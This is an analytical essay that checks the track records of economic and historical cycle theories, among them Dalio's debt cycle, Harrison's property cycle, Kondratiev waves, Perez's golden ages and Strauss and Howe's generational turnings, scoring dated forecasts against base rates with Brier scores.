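Dalio was more specific in September 2018. He wrote in *Applying My Debt Template to Now to Try to See What's Ahead* (Dalio, 2018) that he was more worried about "a couple years out" than about the near term, partly because interest rates had little room to fall. BloombergQuint's *Dalio Says U.S. Two Years From Downturn* reports that he also expected a political and social crisis, a fall in the dollar of as much as 30%, and a milder contraction than in 2008.

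A recession began 17 months later, so on timing alone the forecast did well. If downturns began at random, on average once every six years (the average length of Dalio's short cycle), the chance of at least one beginning between one and three years after a given date would be only 28%. But a virus caused this recession, and Dalio had based his forecast on debt and monetary policy, although he does include pandemics among the forces of history. According to the blog, nobody can know whether a recession would have come without the pandemic, which seems right.

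Dalio's forecast was more accurate about the date than the details. Unemployment reached 14.7% in April 2020, well above its peak after 2008, but the recession was over within months. The dollar did not fall anywhere near 30%. That summer's protests did match the social conflict he expected. It is reasonable to give him some credit for the timing but very little for the mechanism.

Dalio's November 2021 forecast about inflation was better. The Federal Reserve had described the rise in prices as "transitory", but Dalio told Cowen it would last, and inflation rose further in 2022. But he believed the Fed would find the necessary tightening too painful. The Fed began raising rates in March 2022, and in his 2025 book Dalio described inflation as only modestly above target and American growth as moderately strong.

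### The odds of civil war and of a debt crisis

Dalio's estimates of the risk of civil war have risen. In his 2021 book he put it at 30% within ten years, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Why Ray Dalio Thinks We May Be Headed for Civil War*. In May 2024 he said 35% to 40%, as Fortune (2024) reported. Angelo (2026), in *Ray Dalio says the U.S. is a ‘tinderbox’ after the Minneapolis shooting*, quotes an essay from that year in which he put the risk of "some form of civil war" above 50%. By October 2025 he was saying that "a civil war of some sort" was already developing, according to Fortune (2025).

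Only the first of these is close to scoreable, because it has both a probability and an end date. The United States has had one civil war since 1789, which suggests a base rate of about 4% per decade. If there is no civil war by 2031, Dalio's Brier score will be 0.09, compared with 0.002 for a forecaster who gave the base rate. If there is one, he will score 0.49 and the other forecaster 0.92. The later estimates are harder to judge, because "some form of civil war" could mean anything from fighting between armies to a standoff between a governor and the president.

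Dalio's stages don't settle the matter either. In his 2021 book he wrote that deaths in the fighting "almost certainly" mark the move to Stage 6, the civil war stage. After federal agents killed people in Minneapolis in January 2026, he suggested that the United States might be making that move. Fortune (2026) reported that in February he wrote of "great disorder", which is how he defines Stage 6, but in March he wrote that "we are now in Stage 5". Other people have little chance of testing the scheme if Dalio himself can't say clearly when a country has passed from one stage to the next.

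Dalio's 2025 debt forecasts are more useful because they include probabilities and dates. He put the risk at "something like" 65% within five years and 80% within ten. These figures imply a risk of about 19% a year for the first five years and about 11% a year for the next five. That fits poorly with his theory, in which uncontrolled debt keeps growing, so the risk should rise. Even at a constant 19% a year, the risk over ten years would be 88%. But his figures were approximate, so he may simply have been rounding.

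The event also needs a clearer definition. Central banks have bought large amounts of government debt since 2008, which Dalio calls monetization, so whether the event has already happened depends on what counts as "major". His risk gauges for the American government show how hard it is to predict the timing. In March 2025 the long-term gauge stood at 100%, its maximum, and the short-term gauge at 0%.

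### Bridgewater's profits as evidence

Cowen asked Dalio why, if debt and political division predict market returns and everyone can see them, academic research doesn't find the effect. Dalio replied that people should look at investors' long-term track records. In his 2025 book he likewise writes that he is confident the long-term debt cycle exists because he has made a lot of money betting on it.

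Bridgewater's profits are good evidence that the firm was skilled at investing but weak evidence for an 80-year cycle, because the firm does not depend on a few large predictions. Dalio admits to being wrong at least a third of the time, and he controls the risk by making 15 or more unrelated bets. If each of 15 independent bets has a two-thirds chance of success, more than half will succeed 91% of the time. A fund can therefore profit year after year even if its founder is badly wrong about depressions and civil wars. Dalio was beating the market, for example, when he forecast the recession that failed to arrive in 2022. The critical blog post also observes that his economic predictions have hardly affected Bridgewater's results, because the firm relies on quantitative rules.

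An investor such as Bridgewater also needs to be right only about prices, and can change a position within days rather than hold it for the 80 years of a long-term debt cycle. Someone who bets that bonds are too expensive may make money whether prices fall because an era is ending or because an inflation figure is unexpectedly high.

### Credit booms as a warning sign

Economists have tested a narrower idea, that rapid growth in lending leads to financial crises. In *Credit Booms Gone Bust* (2012), Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor collected yearly figures on bank lending in 14 developed countries from 1870 to 2008 and tested whether inflation-adjusted lending growth over the previous five years predicted a crisis. Crises began in just under 4% of country-years. When lending had grown about seven percentage points a year faster than usual, the probability of a crisis rose by about three points,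 to roughly 7%.

The model does modestly better than guessing. Given a randomly chosen crisis year and a randomly chosen quiet year, it assigns the higher risk to the crisis year about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did somewhat worse when Schularick and Taylor used only earlier data to forecast later crises.

Robin Greenwood, Samuel Hanson and colleagues (2022), in *Predictable Financial Crises*, found a stronger signal of crises by combining credit growth with asset prices. They studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016, pairing business loans with stock prices and household loans with house prices. When credit growth over three years was in the top fifth of the sample and price growth was in the top third, the probability of a crisis within the next three years was about 40%, compared with about 7% when neither credit nor prices had grown unusually fast.

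With a 40% chance of a crisis, about six warnings in ten are not followed by one within three years. Roughly a third of the crises also came without this warning. The signal still improves forecasts. When it is on, forecasting 40% gives an average Brier score of 0.24, compared with 0.35 for staying at 7%. The study's main weakness is that many of the crises happened in 2007 and 2008 in countries whose banks had lent to one another, so it contains fewer independent tests than its size suggests.

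Measured credit growth has several advantages over a count of years. It can differ between two countries that both started a new cycle in 1945, and it can fall again if lenders become more careful. It is also more directly linked to crises, because many loans made in the last years of a boom go bad within a few years. There is also far more evidence about it. Schularick and Taylor had almost 2,000 country-years, most of them without a crisis, so they could count false alarms, while Dalio's 500 years of history have room for only about six 80-year cycles per country. As with the mice and the weasels, a forecaster who can measure the current state of the system does not need the cycles to be regular.

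Dalio identifies bubbles partly by debt that grows much faster than income for about three years while asset prices are high, nearly the same signal that Greenwood and colleagues tested. This part of his theory has good support, and it probably explains his success in 2008 better than the 80-year cycle does.

The same research offers less support for his current warnings, which are about government debt. In *Sovereigns versus Banks* (2016), Òscar Jordà, Schularick and Taylor found that private credit booms had predicted financial crises in advanced countries since 1870, while government debt had added little predictive power. High government debt mattered mainly after a crisis, when it slowed the recovery. In 2025, Dalio described the American private sector as in pretty good financial shape. A government can still lose its lenders' confidence without a private credit boom, but that is a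 different event, and these studies don't estimate its probability.

### Politics after a financial crisis

Dalio's claim that financial trouble leads to political conflict also has some support. In *Going to Extremes* (2016), Manuel Funke, Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied more than 800 elections in 20 advanced countries between 1870 and 2014. In the five years after a financial crisis, the far right's share of the vote rose by about 30% on average, for example from 10% to 13%. The far left made no comparable gain. Governments' majorities shrank, parliaments split into more parties, and strikes, riots and demonstrations became more common.

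Ordinary recessions did not have the same effect, even when severe. This may be because voters blame financial crises on bankers and politicians, and resent paying for bailouts. Disputes between lenders and borrowers may also divide people more than a general loss of income. This fits Dalio's argument that debt sets groups against each other over who should pay.

The effect is much smaller than those in his forecasts, however. A few extra points for the far right can change a government, but that is far less severe than a civil war. Most of the political effects also faded within ten years. Because crises came in international waves, particularly in the 1930s and after 2008, the averages depend heavily on a few periods.

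A forecaster who knew what usually follows a financial crisis could have made Turchin's 2010 forecast without any information about elites. But if those effects usually fade within a decade, the 2008 crisis is a poor explanation for the record protests and growing violence of 2025.

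## Long economic waves, the property cycle and the depression forecast for 1990

Dalio's debt cycle could end at any time within a span of about fifty years, but two other theorists named specific years. The economist Ravi Batra forecast a depression for 1990, and the journalist Fred Harrison wrote in 1997 that British house prices would peak in 2007. Believers in longer waves usually date turning points only to within several years.

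### Batra's depression of 1990

Batra taught at Southern Methodist University in Texas. His book *The Great Depression of 1990* reached the top of the *New York Times* bestseller list in late 1987. According to *Dharma and Depressions*, a review in an economics journal, he thought the world was heading "more or less inexorably" for a depression at least as severe as that of the 1930s. He blamed the concentration of wealth and wanted governments to tax wealth. He also advised rich readers to keep cash at home and in a safe deposit box.

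Batra arrived at a date of about 1990 by counting 60 years from the start of the Great Depression. Publishers Weekly's *Books by Ravi Batra and Complete Book Reviews* describes a pattern of 30- and 60-year cycles in American recessions and depressions since the 1780s. *Review of Ravi Batra, The Great Depression of 1990*, by the forecasting researcher Armstrong (1988), describes a graph of American money growth by decade from the 1770s to the 1970s. Growth peaked every third decade, except for a gap of five decades between the 1860s and the 1910s. Batra explained these cycles with the ideas of the Indian guru P. R. Sarkar, who taught that warriors, intellectuals and "acquisitors" take turns leading society. Armstrong objected that Batra neither defined these groups properly nor measured them.

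Random figures for each decade would also peak about every thirty years on average, as the money graph does, because each figure has a one-in-three chance of being higher than both its neighbors. The evenness of Batra's peaks is more unusual. About a third of the gaps between peaks in a random series are exactly three steps long, so the chance that at least five out of six would be is roughly 2%. But Batra could choose among many economic series and ten ways of dividing the years into decades, which made an even pattern easier to find by chance. Armstrong suggested starting the decades in years ending in 5 and checking other countries.

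The graph contains only six cycles, and two centuries of American history have room for only three 60-year ones.

A recession began in the United States in July 1990, but it lasted eight months and unemployment stayed below 8%, compared with a peak of about 25% in the 1930s. Batra gave no probability, but if "more or less inexorably" means 90%, his Brier score is 0.81, while someone who put the chance of a depression at 10% would score 0.01.

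In SMU's 2008 profile *Prophet of Boom (and Bust)*, his supporters said that most of his other predictions had come true on a different timeline. The radio host Thom Hartmann suggested that loans from China and other countries had delayed the depression until about 2008. An 18-year delay means the original forecast failed and was replaced by a new one. Armstrong had joked that the author of such a book can't lose, because if the disaster doesn't come he can say that people took his advice. But Batra's career suffered, as scholarly journals lost interest in his articles and he missed promotions and pay raises.

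### Land, credit and the 18-year cycle

Harrison's *The Power in the Land* (1983) had also forecast trouble for around 1990. It predicted a peak in land values followed by a recession, but not a depression like that of the 1930s. The recession therefore improved Harrison's reputation, although it damaged Batra's.

His theory comes from the nineteenth-century economist Henry George. When demand for most goods rises, producers make more of them, which holds the price down. Nobody can make more land, so its price rises instead. Buyers then expect further increases and pay more, pushing the price up again. *The Secret Life of Real Estate*, a review of a book on the cycle, explains how banks add to the boom. Owners borrow against land that has risen in value and spend the loans on more land. Eventually rents and house prices take so much from businesses and households that speculators can't find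 buyers. Prices fall, the collateral loses value and banks stop lending.

George's theory explains why land booms end in busts, but not why the cycle should take 18 years. Harrison divides the cycle into a 14-year expansion and a slump of about four years. He links the 14 years to the time developers once needed to repay loans at 5%. A dip splits the expansion into two halves of seven years, roughly the life of an average mortgage. Jacobson (2026), in *Will the Housing Market Crash in 2026?*, sympathizes with George's theory but thinks these figures sound more like rules of thumb than laws of nature. Mortgage terms and interest rates have also changed greatly since the nineteenth century, so it would be surprising if the cycle had kept the same length.

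The 18-year figure comes from Homer Hoyt's study of a century of Chicago land values. In the American record that Jacobson examines, six intervals between peaks up to 1925 each lasted about 17 to 19 years. The next peak came 48 years later, in 1973, followed by intervals of 6, 10 and 17 years. Defenders of the cycle attribute the long gap to the world wars and the rebuilding afterwards, and treat the 1979 peak as a mid-cycle dip. These adjustments, which Jacobson concedes look like "massaging the data", reduce the standard deviation of the intervals from over 11 years to less than one.

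Broader data give the cycle little support. Chris Parker, who worked on land markets at the New Zealand Treasury, commented on Jacobson's essay and cited a study of 11 countries in which average real land prices fell from about 1897 to 1942 and did not rise sharply until the late 1980s. Kufenko tested economic series for several cycle lengths at once and found that cycles of 15 to 25 years were probably spurious.

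The United States provides at most eight repetitions of the cycle, six of them before 1925. Only the last two, ending around 1990 and 2007, came after Harrison published his theory. Booms in other countries add less evidence than they seem to, because lending and interest rates often move together across borders.

### The forecast of the 2008 crash

Harrison published his forecast of the next crash well in advance. In the Systemic Risk Centre's *Rent induced Recessions* (2026), he recalls writing to Tony Blair and Gordon Brown after the 1997 election that house prices would peak in 2007 and a severe recession would follow. He made the same prediction in a 1997 book and in *Boom Bust: House Prices, Banking and the Depression of 2010* (2005). In August 2005, when many people thought the boom was nearly over, he predicted in *Bust will follow boom* that it would last another three years. British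 prices peaked in the last quarter of 2007. *Narrative*, a page by advocates of the theory, reports that the American economist Fred Foldvary also predicted in 1997 that the next major bust would come "around 2008".

If such peaks came at random, once every 18 years on average, a given three-year window would have a 15% chance of containing one, and two correct forecasts in a row, for about 1990 and 2007, would have about a 2% chance. Harrison's record is better than Dalio's or Batra's. But if fifty people with different cycles had each made two such forecasts, about one would have been right both times by chance. Harrison also had to choose 1973 rather than 1979 as his starting point. His dates for the second crash varied a little, with a price peak in 2007, an end to the boom in 2008 and a depression in 2010.

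Jacobson's main objection is that investors would have noticed a simple and reliable cycle long ago, and by selling early they would have changed the date of the crash. This argument is weaker for houses than for stocks, since most owners live in their houses and can't easily profit from a fall in prices, but it still counts against a cycle whose dates anyone can work out in advance.

### The 2026 test

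In June 2021, Property118's *What do you think of this 18 year property cycle forecast?* reported Harrison's prediction that prices would rise until a crash in 2026. His Systemic Risk Centre article of June 2026 predicts that house prices will stop rising in 2026 and that a recession will end the cycle in 2028. The earlier forecast of a 2026 crash may have been shorthand, because his 2021 book also put the peak before the recession.

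Jacobson compared the theory with American housing figures up to about spring 2026:

| Indicator | Recent level | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Index of house prices relative to rents | About 135 since 2022 | 127 at the 2006 peak |
| Real estate and leasing as a share of GDP | About 14% | Close to the record |
| Household debt | $18.6 trillion, a record | Not unusually high relative to income |
| Unsold new houses | 7 to 10 months' supply since 2022 | Usually 5 to 6 |
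| Housing affordability index (lower is worse) | About 100 | About 150 in 2018 |

He counts every indicator except debt as fitting the theory. But prices relative to rents and the supply of unsold houses have been high since 2022, so they would have fit equally well in any of the past four years. Real estate's share of GDP is a poor measure of land prices because it includes ordinary rents. Houses have become less affordable partly because mortgage rates rose, whereas under the theory credit should be easy at the end of a boom. Debt is the indicator closest to the proposed mechanism, but it fits the theory worst. About 90% of American mortgages have low fixed rates, which leaves far fewer owners at risk of default than in 2008.

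As of early December 2026, it is too early to judge Harrison's forecast. House price statistics appear with a delay, and forecasters can recognize a peak only after prices have fallen for some time, so nobody can confirm a 2026 peak until well into 2027. The window for the recession runs to the end of 2028. Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, expects prices to grow until 2029, so this is an unusually clear test. Harrison will have been wrong if British prices keep rising through 2027 and 2028.

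A recession without an earlier fall in house prices would be weak evidence for Harrison's theory because, as with Dalio's 2018 forecast, there is about a 28% chance that a recession would start within a two-year window by luck. Harrison also makes an exception for overwhelming events such as a world war. The exception is reasonable, but his followers have already used it to excuse a gap of half a century.

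### The evidence for Kondratiev waves

In the 1920s Kondratiev examined 25 series of prices, interest rates, wages, trade and production, mainly from Britain, France and the United States. He found waves of about 50 years, with peaks around 1814, 1873 and 1917 and low points around 1790, 1848 and 1893.

Prices provide the best evidence for long waves. In *The Long Wave Debate 3*, a 1988 chapter, the political scientist Joshua Goldstein reports another scholar's figures for the United States. Prices rose by 1.7% a year from 1800 to 1814, fell by 1.9% a year until 1843, rose until 1864, fell until 1896, rose by 5.8% a year until 1920 and then fell until 1940. The rises and falls alternate partly because the scholar used high and low points in prices to divide the periods. The length of the swings is more interesting, since the peaks are 50 and 56 years apart. But the peaks came at or soon after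 the end of the War of 1812, the Civil War and the First World War, and wars usually cause inflation. Kondratiev argued that the economic wave helped to cause wars. With only three peaks, it is very hard to tell which explanation is right.

The long wave in prices later disappeared. Goldstein describes a statistical study of four countries that found a cycle of 50 to 60 years in prices between 1770 and 1930. When the researcher extended the data to 1977, the researcher found "no trace" of one. Prices rose almost continuously after the Second World War.

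The evidence from production was weaker. Kondratiev found waves in only 11 of 21 series on production and consumption. To see them, he had to remove long-term growth by fitting a different curve to each series, then smooth what was left. Slutsky showed that smoothing can create waves by itself. When Oparin, a Soviet critic, extended some of the series by a few years and fitted new curves, the size and timing of the waves changed. In his own analysis, Oparin found long waves only in prices and long-term interest rates.

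Goldstein compared the dates that 33 scholars had proposed for long waves and found that they agreed closely. However, many of the scholars had used the same price records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 33 independent datings would be. The agreement also broke down after 1945, when prices and production stopped moving together. Walt Rostow, who relied on prices, put a low point in 1972, while Jaap van Duijn, who relied on industrial production, put a peak in 1973. Rostow's dating therefore implied that the world economy was entering a long upswing in the early 1970s, and van Duijn's implied a long downswing.

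### Tests with fewer than three waves

The best-known modern test, Korotayev and Tsirel's *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics* (2010), looks for regular cycles in world economic growth from 1871 to 2007. In the original data, a cycle of 52 or 53 years accounted for about 5% of the variation in growth and was not statistically significant. Korotayev and Tsirel then replaced the figures for 1914 to 1946 with a constant, because the wars and the Depression had caused violent swings. This brought the long wave close to significance. When they combined it with a 17-year cycle, which they treated as part of the same wave, the probability of getting such a result by chance fell to between 4% and 5%.

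This is weak support because the replaced years are about a quarter of the record and include the Great Depression, which a theory of long booms and slumps should explain above all. The two researchers acknowledged this, and also that they had fewer than three waves to work with. In 1992 another economist, Rainer Metz, had reported long waves in production after a similar correction for the wars, but he later withdrew the finding.

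*Are Long Waves 50 Years?* (Hecht, 2023) is more favorable. Hecht reanalyzed Kondratiev's data with a method that estimates the growth trend and the cycles together, and found an average length of 49 years. He also found that nearly all the waves sustained themselves rather than depending on outside shocks. But these data suggested the theory, so fitting them isn't a retrodiction. None of his models produced a 50-year cycle for English wheat prices from before 1790. Long-wave researchers call their shortage of data the "*n* = 2.5" problem, after the number of waves in Kondratiev's longest series. Adding the later waves in production brings the total to four at most, and scholars disagree about their dates.

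The theory gave little guidance after the 2008 crisis. In January 2010, Korotayev and Tsirel said they could not decide whether a long downswing had begun or the crisis was a pause in an upswing that would resume in 2011 or 2012 and peak between 2018 and 2020. *The Recent Global Crisis under the Light of the Long Wave Theory* predicted a decade of worldwide expansion, while *Which Countries Generate Kondratieff Waves in Global GDP Growth Rate Dynamics* dates a downswing from 2007 or 2008 and gives no end date. The world economy then grew moderately until the pandemic, a result that supporters of either view could accept. If a downswing lasts half of a 40- to 60-year wave, one that began in 2007 or 2008 should end between about 2028 and 2038.

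### Perez's golden ages

Most believers in long waves now attribute them to clusters of new technology. The best-known version is by the Venezuelan scholar Carlota Perez, who identifies five technological revolutions since the 1770s. The first began with textile machinery and canals, the second with steam and railways, the third with steel and heavy engineering, the fourth with cars and mass production, and the fifth with computers and telecommunications.

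Perez (2012), in *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages*, divides each technological revolution into two periods of two or three decades each. During "installation", investors pour money into the new technology and its infrastructure. Established firms resist it, inequality grows, and speculation ends in a crash. The crash weakens financiers and creates public pressure for regulation and social spending. If governments respond well, "deployment" follows. This is a golden age in which the technology spreads through the whole economy and most people benefit. In her account, the railway panic of the late 1840s led to the Victorian boom, and the crash of 1929 led, after a long delay, to the prosperity of the 1950s and 1960s.

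Her theory had one apparent success, the 2008 crisis. Wladawsky-Berger (2011), in *unleashing the next age of prosperity*, recalls asking her several times after the dot-com crash of 2000 whether deployment was about to begin. She replied that the real crash had not happened yet, because investors were still chasing short-term gains in assets such as housing. However, he published this recollection after the crisis, and it includes no date or probability.

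The golden age did not follow. In 2012 Perez wrote that the pendulum was "ready to swing back" if governments adopted the right policies, but the American economy grew by a little over 2% a year in the 2010s, about half its rate in the 1950s and 1960s. She told Wladawsky-Berger (2022) that the information revolution was still "far from complete". In *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (Lebdioui, 2025), she said the golden age "could be what lies ahead". She also said that income inequality had kept growing because governments responded to both crashes with cheap money for the financial sector. Her website links to an August 2025 article headlined "Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI", so the 2008 crisis may no longer count as the decisive one.

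The delay before the golden age is now longer than any in Perez's scheme. Past turning points between the crash and the golden age lasted from two to 17 years, according to strategy+business' *Are We on the Verge of a New Golden Age*. The end of 2026 is 18 years after the 2008 crisis and 26 years after the dot-com crash. Perez does not consider this a refutation, because she has always said that golden ages depend on political choices. That view of history is sensible, but it makes the forecast almost impossible to refute, because governments can be blamed for failing to act if prosperity doesn't come.

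The historical sequence is also less regular than her scheme suggests. In 2012 she placed the Belle Époque after the financial panics of the early 1890s in Argentina and Australia, but in the 2025 interview she dated that golden age from 1871, twenty years earlier. She may have used historians' usual dates, but on those dates the boom came before the crash.

Even on the more favorable dates, only four revolutions have completed the sequence, and Perez used all four to build the theory. The information revolution is the theory's first real test. It has had two crashes so far, but not the golden age that should follow under the theory.

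## Generational cycles and The Fourth Turning

The writer William Strauss and the economist Neil Howe expect a golden age to follow a national crisis, rather than a financial crash as Perez does. In *The Fourth Turning* (1997), they predicted that America's next crisis would start around 2005, climax around 2020 and resolve around 2025 or 2026.

### From child-raising to crisis

The cycle has four "turnings" of about 20 years each. Strauss and Howe date the last High, a confident period of strong institutions, to 1946–1964. In the Awakening that followed, young people attacked the social order on moral grounds. An Unraveling began in 1984, as institutions weakened and individualism grew. The fourth turning is a Crisis, which destroys the old order and builds a new one.

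Howe explains the mechanism in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 202*. The same event affects people differently depending on their age. In a great war, for instance, young adults have to fight while children have to keep out of the way. Styles of child-raising also alternate between strict protection and neglect. The result is four types of generation, always in the same order:

- Prophets grow up indulged after a crisis and lead the next Awakening as young adults. The baby boomers are the latest example.
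- Nomads grow up neglected during the Awakening and become tough and practical, like Generation X.
- Heroes grow up protected during the Unraveling and fight the next crisis as young adults. The generation that fought the Second World War were Heroes, and Strauss and Howe gave Millennials the same role.
- Artists are children during the crisis and grow up cautious and conformist.

After about 80 years, uncompromising Prophets are the elders and a new generation of Heroes is reaching adulthood. According to *The Long View*, an early review of the book, Strauss and Howe think certain combinations of generations make a society accident-prone, so an event that would have had little effect ten years earlier can set off a crisis. Turchin similarly separates pressures from triggers, and his 50-year cycle also depends on generations forgetting. But Strauss and Howe do not measure the pressure, so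 a forecaster must rely almost entirely on birth dates.

### Checking the timetable

Strauss and Howe expected the crisis to begin "around the year 2005, perhaps a few years before or after". Howe believes it began with the financial crisis. "2007, 2008 was very close to what we predicted," he says in Lichtenberg (2023), *The creator of ‘generational research’ on why Taylor Swift is the ‘iconic’ millennial*.

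Slope of Hope's *The Fourth Turning* quotes Strauss and Howe as writing that the spark might seem "as ominous as a financial crash" or "as ordinary as a national election". The United States holds a national election every two years, so at least one event between 2002 and 2008 was bound to fit that description. Forecasting a financial crisis specifically would have been a respectable success, because the chance of one in those seven years was about 25% at Schularick and Taylor's rate of about 4% a year.

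Even people who accept the theory disagree about when the crisis began. The historian David Kaiser, a friend of Strauss, recalls in History Unfolding (2023) that Strauss at first thought it began with the attacks of September 11, 2001. Both men dropped that view when the country became more divided, but Kaiser has since returned to it. Supply Side Liberal's *William Strauss and Neil Howe's American Prophecy in 'The Fourth Turning'* puts the start at about 2003. In their first book, *Generations* (1991), Strauss and Howe had expected the next crisis in the 2020s.

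The year 2020 was a plausible climax. The pandemic eventually killed more than a million Americans, more than any of the country's wars, and there were also mass protests and a disputed election. Hedgeye, the investment research firm where Howe works, has promoted his theory by pointing out that it put the climax in 2020. But Howe thinks the climax is still to come, and in May 2025 he told Taggart that "we still ain't seen nothing yet" (Taggart 2025, *Neil Howe*). About 20 years after *The Fourth Turning* appeared, an interviewer on Hedgeye gave Howe's end date as around 2030. In *The Fourth Turning Is Here* (2023), Howe expects a climax by the early 2030s, according to the podcast page *Neil Howe*.

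Strauss and Howe had written that a crisis can come early or late. Since the crisis started in 2008, a generous scorer might shift the whole timetable three years later, which would put the climax in 2023. Howe's new date is most of a decade after that, so the original forecast of the climax was wrong. The 2023 book makes a new forecast, which will have failed if no climax has come by about 2035.

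The 1997 book also predicted that "sometime before the year 2025" America would pass through a "great gate in history" comparable to the Revolution, the Civil War, or the Depression and Second World War together. Strauss and Howe wrote that the crisis "cannot be averted", which suggests a probability of at least 95%. Three such upheavals had occurred in the 221 years since 1776, so the base rate for a 28-year window was about 32%. If America did not pass through the gate in time, as Howe's own dates imply, their forecast has a Brier score of 0.90, compared with 0.10 for a forecast at the base rate.

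### Checking the content

Strauss and Howe gave five examples of events that might start the crisis: a fight over money between the states and the federal government, a threat of nuclear terrorism, a deadlock over the federal budget, a new infectious disease, and a threat of war in the former Soviet Union. They called it "highly unlikely" that any one of them would happen. Kaiser writes that versions of all five have since happened.

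The list was perceptive, but it owed little to the theory of generations. Terrorists had already bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, and a budget dispute had shut down the federal government in 1995. In *Predicting Terrorism*, the sociologist Ted Goertzel compares the book with an ordinary expert forecast by Marvin Cetron. In 1994 Cetron warned of an "age of superterrorism" within 15 years and mentioned the World Trade Center as the kind of target that would attract attackers. His forecast, which came from studying terrorism, was more specific than Strauss and Howe's.

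The book also forecast what life would be like during the crisis. The table scores some of these forecasts, using *The Long View*'s summaries for several of them.

| Forecast for the crisis | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trust in government collapses | Hit: only about 20% of Americans trust the federal government, though trust was about as low in 1994 |
| Severe economic hardship | Hit in 2008–09 and briefly in 2020 |
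| Free trade goes out of favor | Hit: both parties have supported tariffs |
| Voters demand more government and accept much higher taxes | Mostly a miss: emergency spending was huge, but Congress cut taxes in 2017 and 2025 |
| Young people probably face a military draft | Miss |
| Women leave politics and industry | Miss: Congress has more than twice as many women as in 1997 |
| Churchgoing increases | Miss: it has fallen |
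| Americans reach a "resolute new consensus" | Miss |

Strauss and Howe were mostly right in predicting weak institutions and distrust, but those conditions also define what they call an Unraveling. They were wrong about renewal, because people have not pulled together as they are supposed to in a Crisis. By their definitions, the United States since 2008 looks at least as much like a long Unraveling as a Crisis.

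Their forecast for Millennials had a similar result. In the theory, Millennials are Heroes, who grow up to be team-oriented optimists. Howe told Lichtenberg that Millennials do rely on one another and like volunteering, but his 2023 book describes them as "chronically stressed" and skeptical of capitalism. More importantly, Strauss and Howe expected baby boomer leaders to mobilize Millennials as Franklin Roosevelt mobilized the young in the 1930s and 1940s. Kaiser argues that this did not happen after 2001 or 2008, and that most Millennials are now too old to be mobilized that way.

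Howe avoids this conclusion partly by moving the last Millennial birth year to 2005, while the Pew Research Center uses 1996. By Pew's definition the youngest Millennials are about 30, but by Howe's they are about 21 and could still be young adults in a crisis in the early 2030s. Kaiser prefers a cutoff close to Pew's because college teachers noticed a marked change in the students who arrived from about 2014.

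### Five crises and a missing generation

The strongest evidence for the cycle is the even spacing of past crises. Goertzel reproduces a table from the first book that gives the year each crisis began: the threat of the Spanish Armada in 1580, England's Glorious Revolution in 1675, the American Revolution in 1773, the American Civil War in 1857 and the Depression in 1932. The gaps are 95, 98, 84 and 75 years, all within 15% of their average. Random events would be spaced that evenly only about once in 600 times.

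That figure is less impressive because Strauss and Howe chose the crises themselves. Their list leaves out the English Civil War, which began in 1642 and led to the king's execution. Adding it replaces the 95-year gap with gaps of 62 and 33 years. The list also switches from England to America partway through, and it omits the First World War, which Strauss and Howe place in an Unraveling. The blog post *What Merit Is There Really to the Strauss-Howe Generational Hypothesis?* objects that they classified the war by its date rather than its severity.

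The American Civil War, one of only three American crises on the list, does not fit the mechanism. Strauss and Howe think it came five or ten years too early. Their Civil War cycle lasted only 67 years by the dates in CDAMM's *Strauss-Howe Generational Theory*, an entry in a reference work on millenarian movements, and it produced no Hero generation.

Generation length is also flexible. In the same entry, generations last from 16 to 29 years, so four could take anywhere from 64 to 116 years. An author who can set the boundaries after the event can fit the theory to many different histories. An army strategist who finds the theory useful, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, concedes that nobody can falsify it. That is true of the general scheme, but some of the dated forecasts have failed.

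### Whether generations really differ

The theory also depends on lasting differences between generations, which are hard to measure. Young and old people may disagree because of their ages or because of when they were born, and events may change everyone's opinions at once. Researchers cannot fully separate these three influences, because a person's birth year is the current year minus their age.

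Suppose support for some policy rises by one point a year in every age group. Everyone could be changing their minds at the same rate, or each year's newborns could be growing up one point more favorable than the last while everyone also becomes one point more favorable with each year of age. The polls would look identical in both cases. Without further assumptions, researchers can detect only departures from steady trends, such as a jump between people born in 1960 and in 1961. Strauss and Howe predict such departures, since their generational types alternate, but regular opinion polls began only in the 1930s and cover barely one full cycle.

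Howe's favorite evidence is a survey of American college freshmen. In 1966 most thought a meaningful philosophy of life was more important than being well off, and by 1996 most thought the opposite. Freshmen are always about the same age, so age cannot explain the change. But the survey can't show whether a new generation had different values or the whole country had become more interested in money. Goertzel, in *Generational Cycles in American History*, adds that answers to other questions, such as how important it is to help people in difficulty, showed no generational shift.

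William Mayer compared age groups using better data, from hundreds of poll questions asked between 1960 and 1988. Goertzel reports that Mayer found generational effects important for opinions on social and cultural issues but not on foreign policy or the economy. So generations can differ, but these findings are poor support for the theory that generational character leads to depressions and total wars.

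Even real differences between generations would not show that generations cause crises. The sociologist Norman Ryder, whom CDAMM quotes, argued in 1965 that social change makes generations different and so contributes to conflict between them, but that this "cannot justify a theory that social change is produced by that conflict".

### The Schlesingers' political tides

The historians Arthur Schlesinger Sr. and his son Arthur Schlesinger Jr. made more modest forecasts about political moods and did better. In *Tides of American Politics* (1939), the elder Schlesinger divided American history since 1765 into ten alternating liberal and conservative periods, averaging 16.6 years. He set aside two outliers, an eight-year liberal period around the Civil War and the 32-year conservative period that followed. The remaining liberal periods averaged 16.5 years and the conservative ones 15. To forecast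 the next shifts, he added these averages to 1931, when he thought the latest liberal period had begun.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Father, 1924 | Conservative mood lasts until 1932 | Hit |
| Father, 1939 | Liberal mood ends in 1947 or 1948 | Partial hit: Republicans won Congress in 1946, but Truman won in 1948 |
| Father, 1939 and 1949 | Liberal turn in about 1963, later 1962 | Hit: Kennedy took office in 1961 and major reforms followed |
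| Father, 1949 | Conservative turn in 1978 | Hit: Reagan won in 1980 |
| Son, 1972 | George McGovern wins the presidency | Miss: he lost 49 states |
| Son, 1986 | Liberal revival in the 1990s | Partial hit: Clinton won in 1992, but Republicans took Congress in 1994 |

The father's record is good, and he published his forecasts well in advance. Time reported his 1939 forecast when polls pointed to a Republican victory in 1940, but the Republicans lost. One way to estimate how likely he was to succeed by luck is to count a forecast as correct if the White House passes to the party it implies at an election within two years of the forecast date. A randomly chosen year between 1949 and 2026 would pass this test 38% of the time for a conservative turn and 32% for a liberal one. Both of his 1949 forecasts passed, which would happen by luck about one time in eight.

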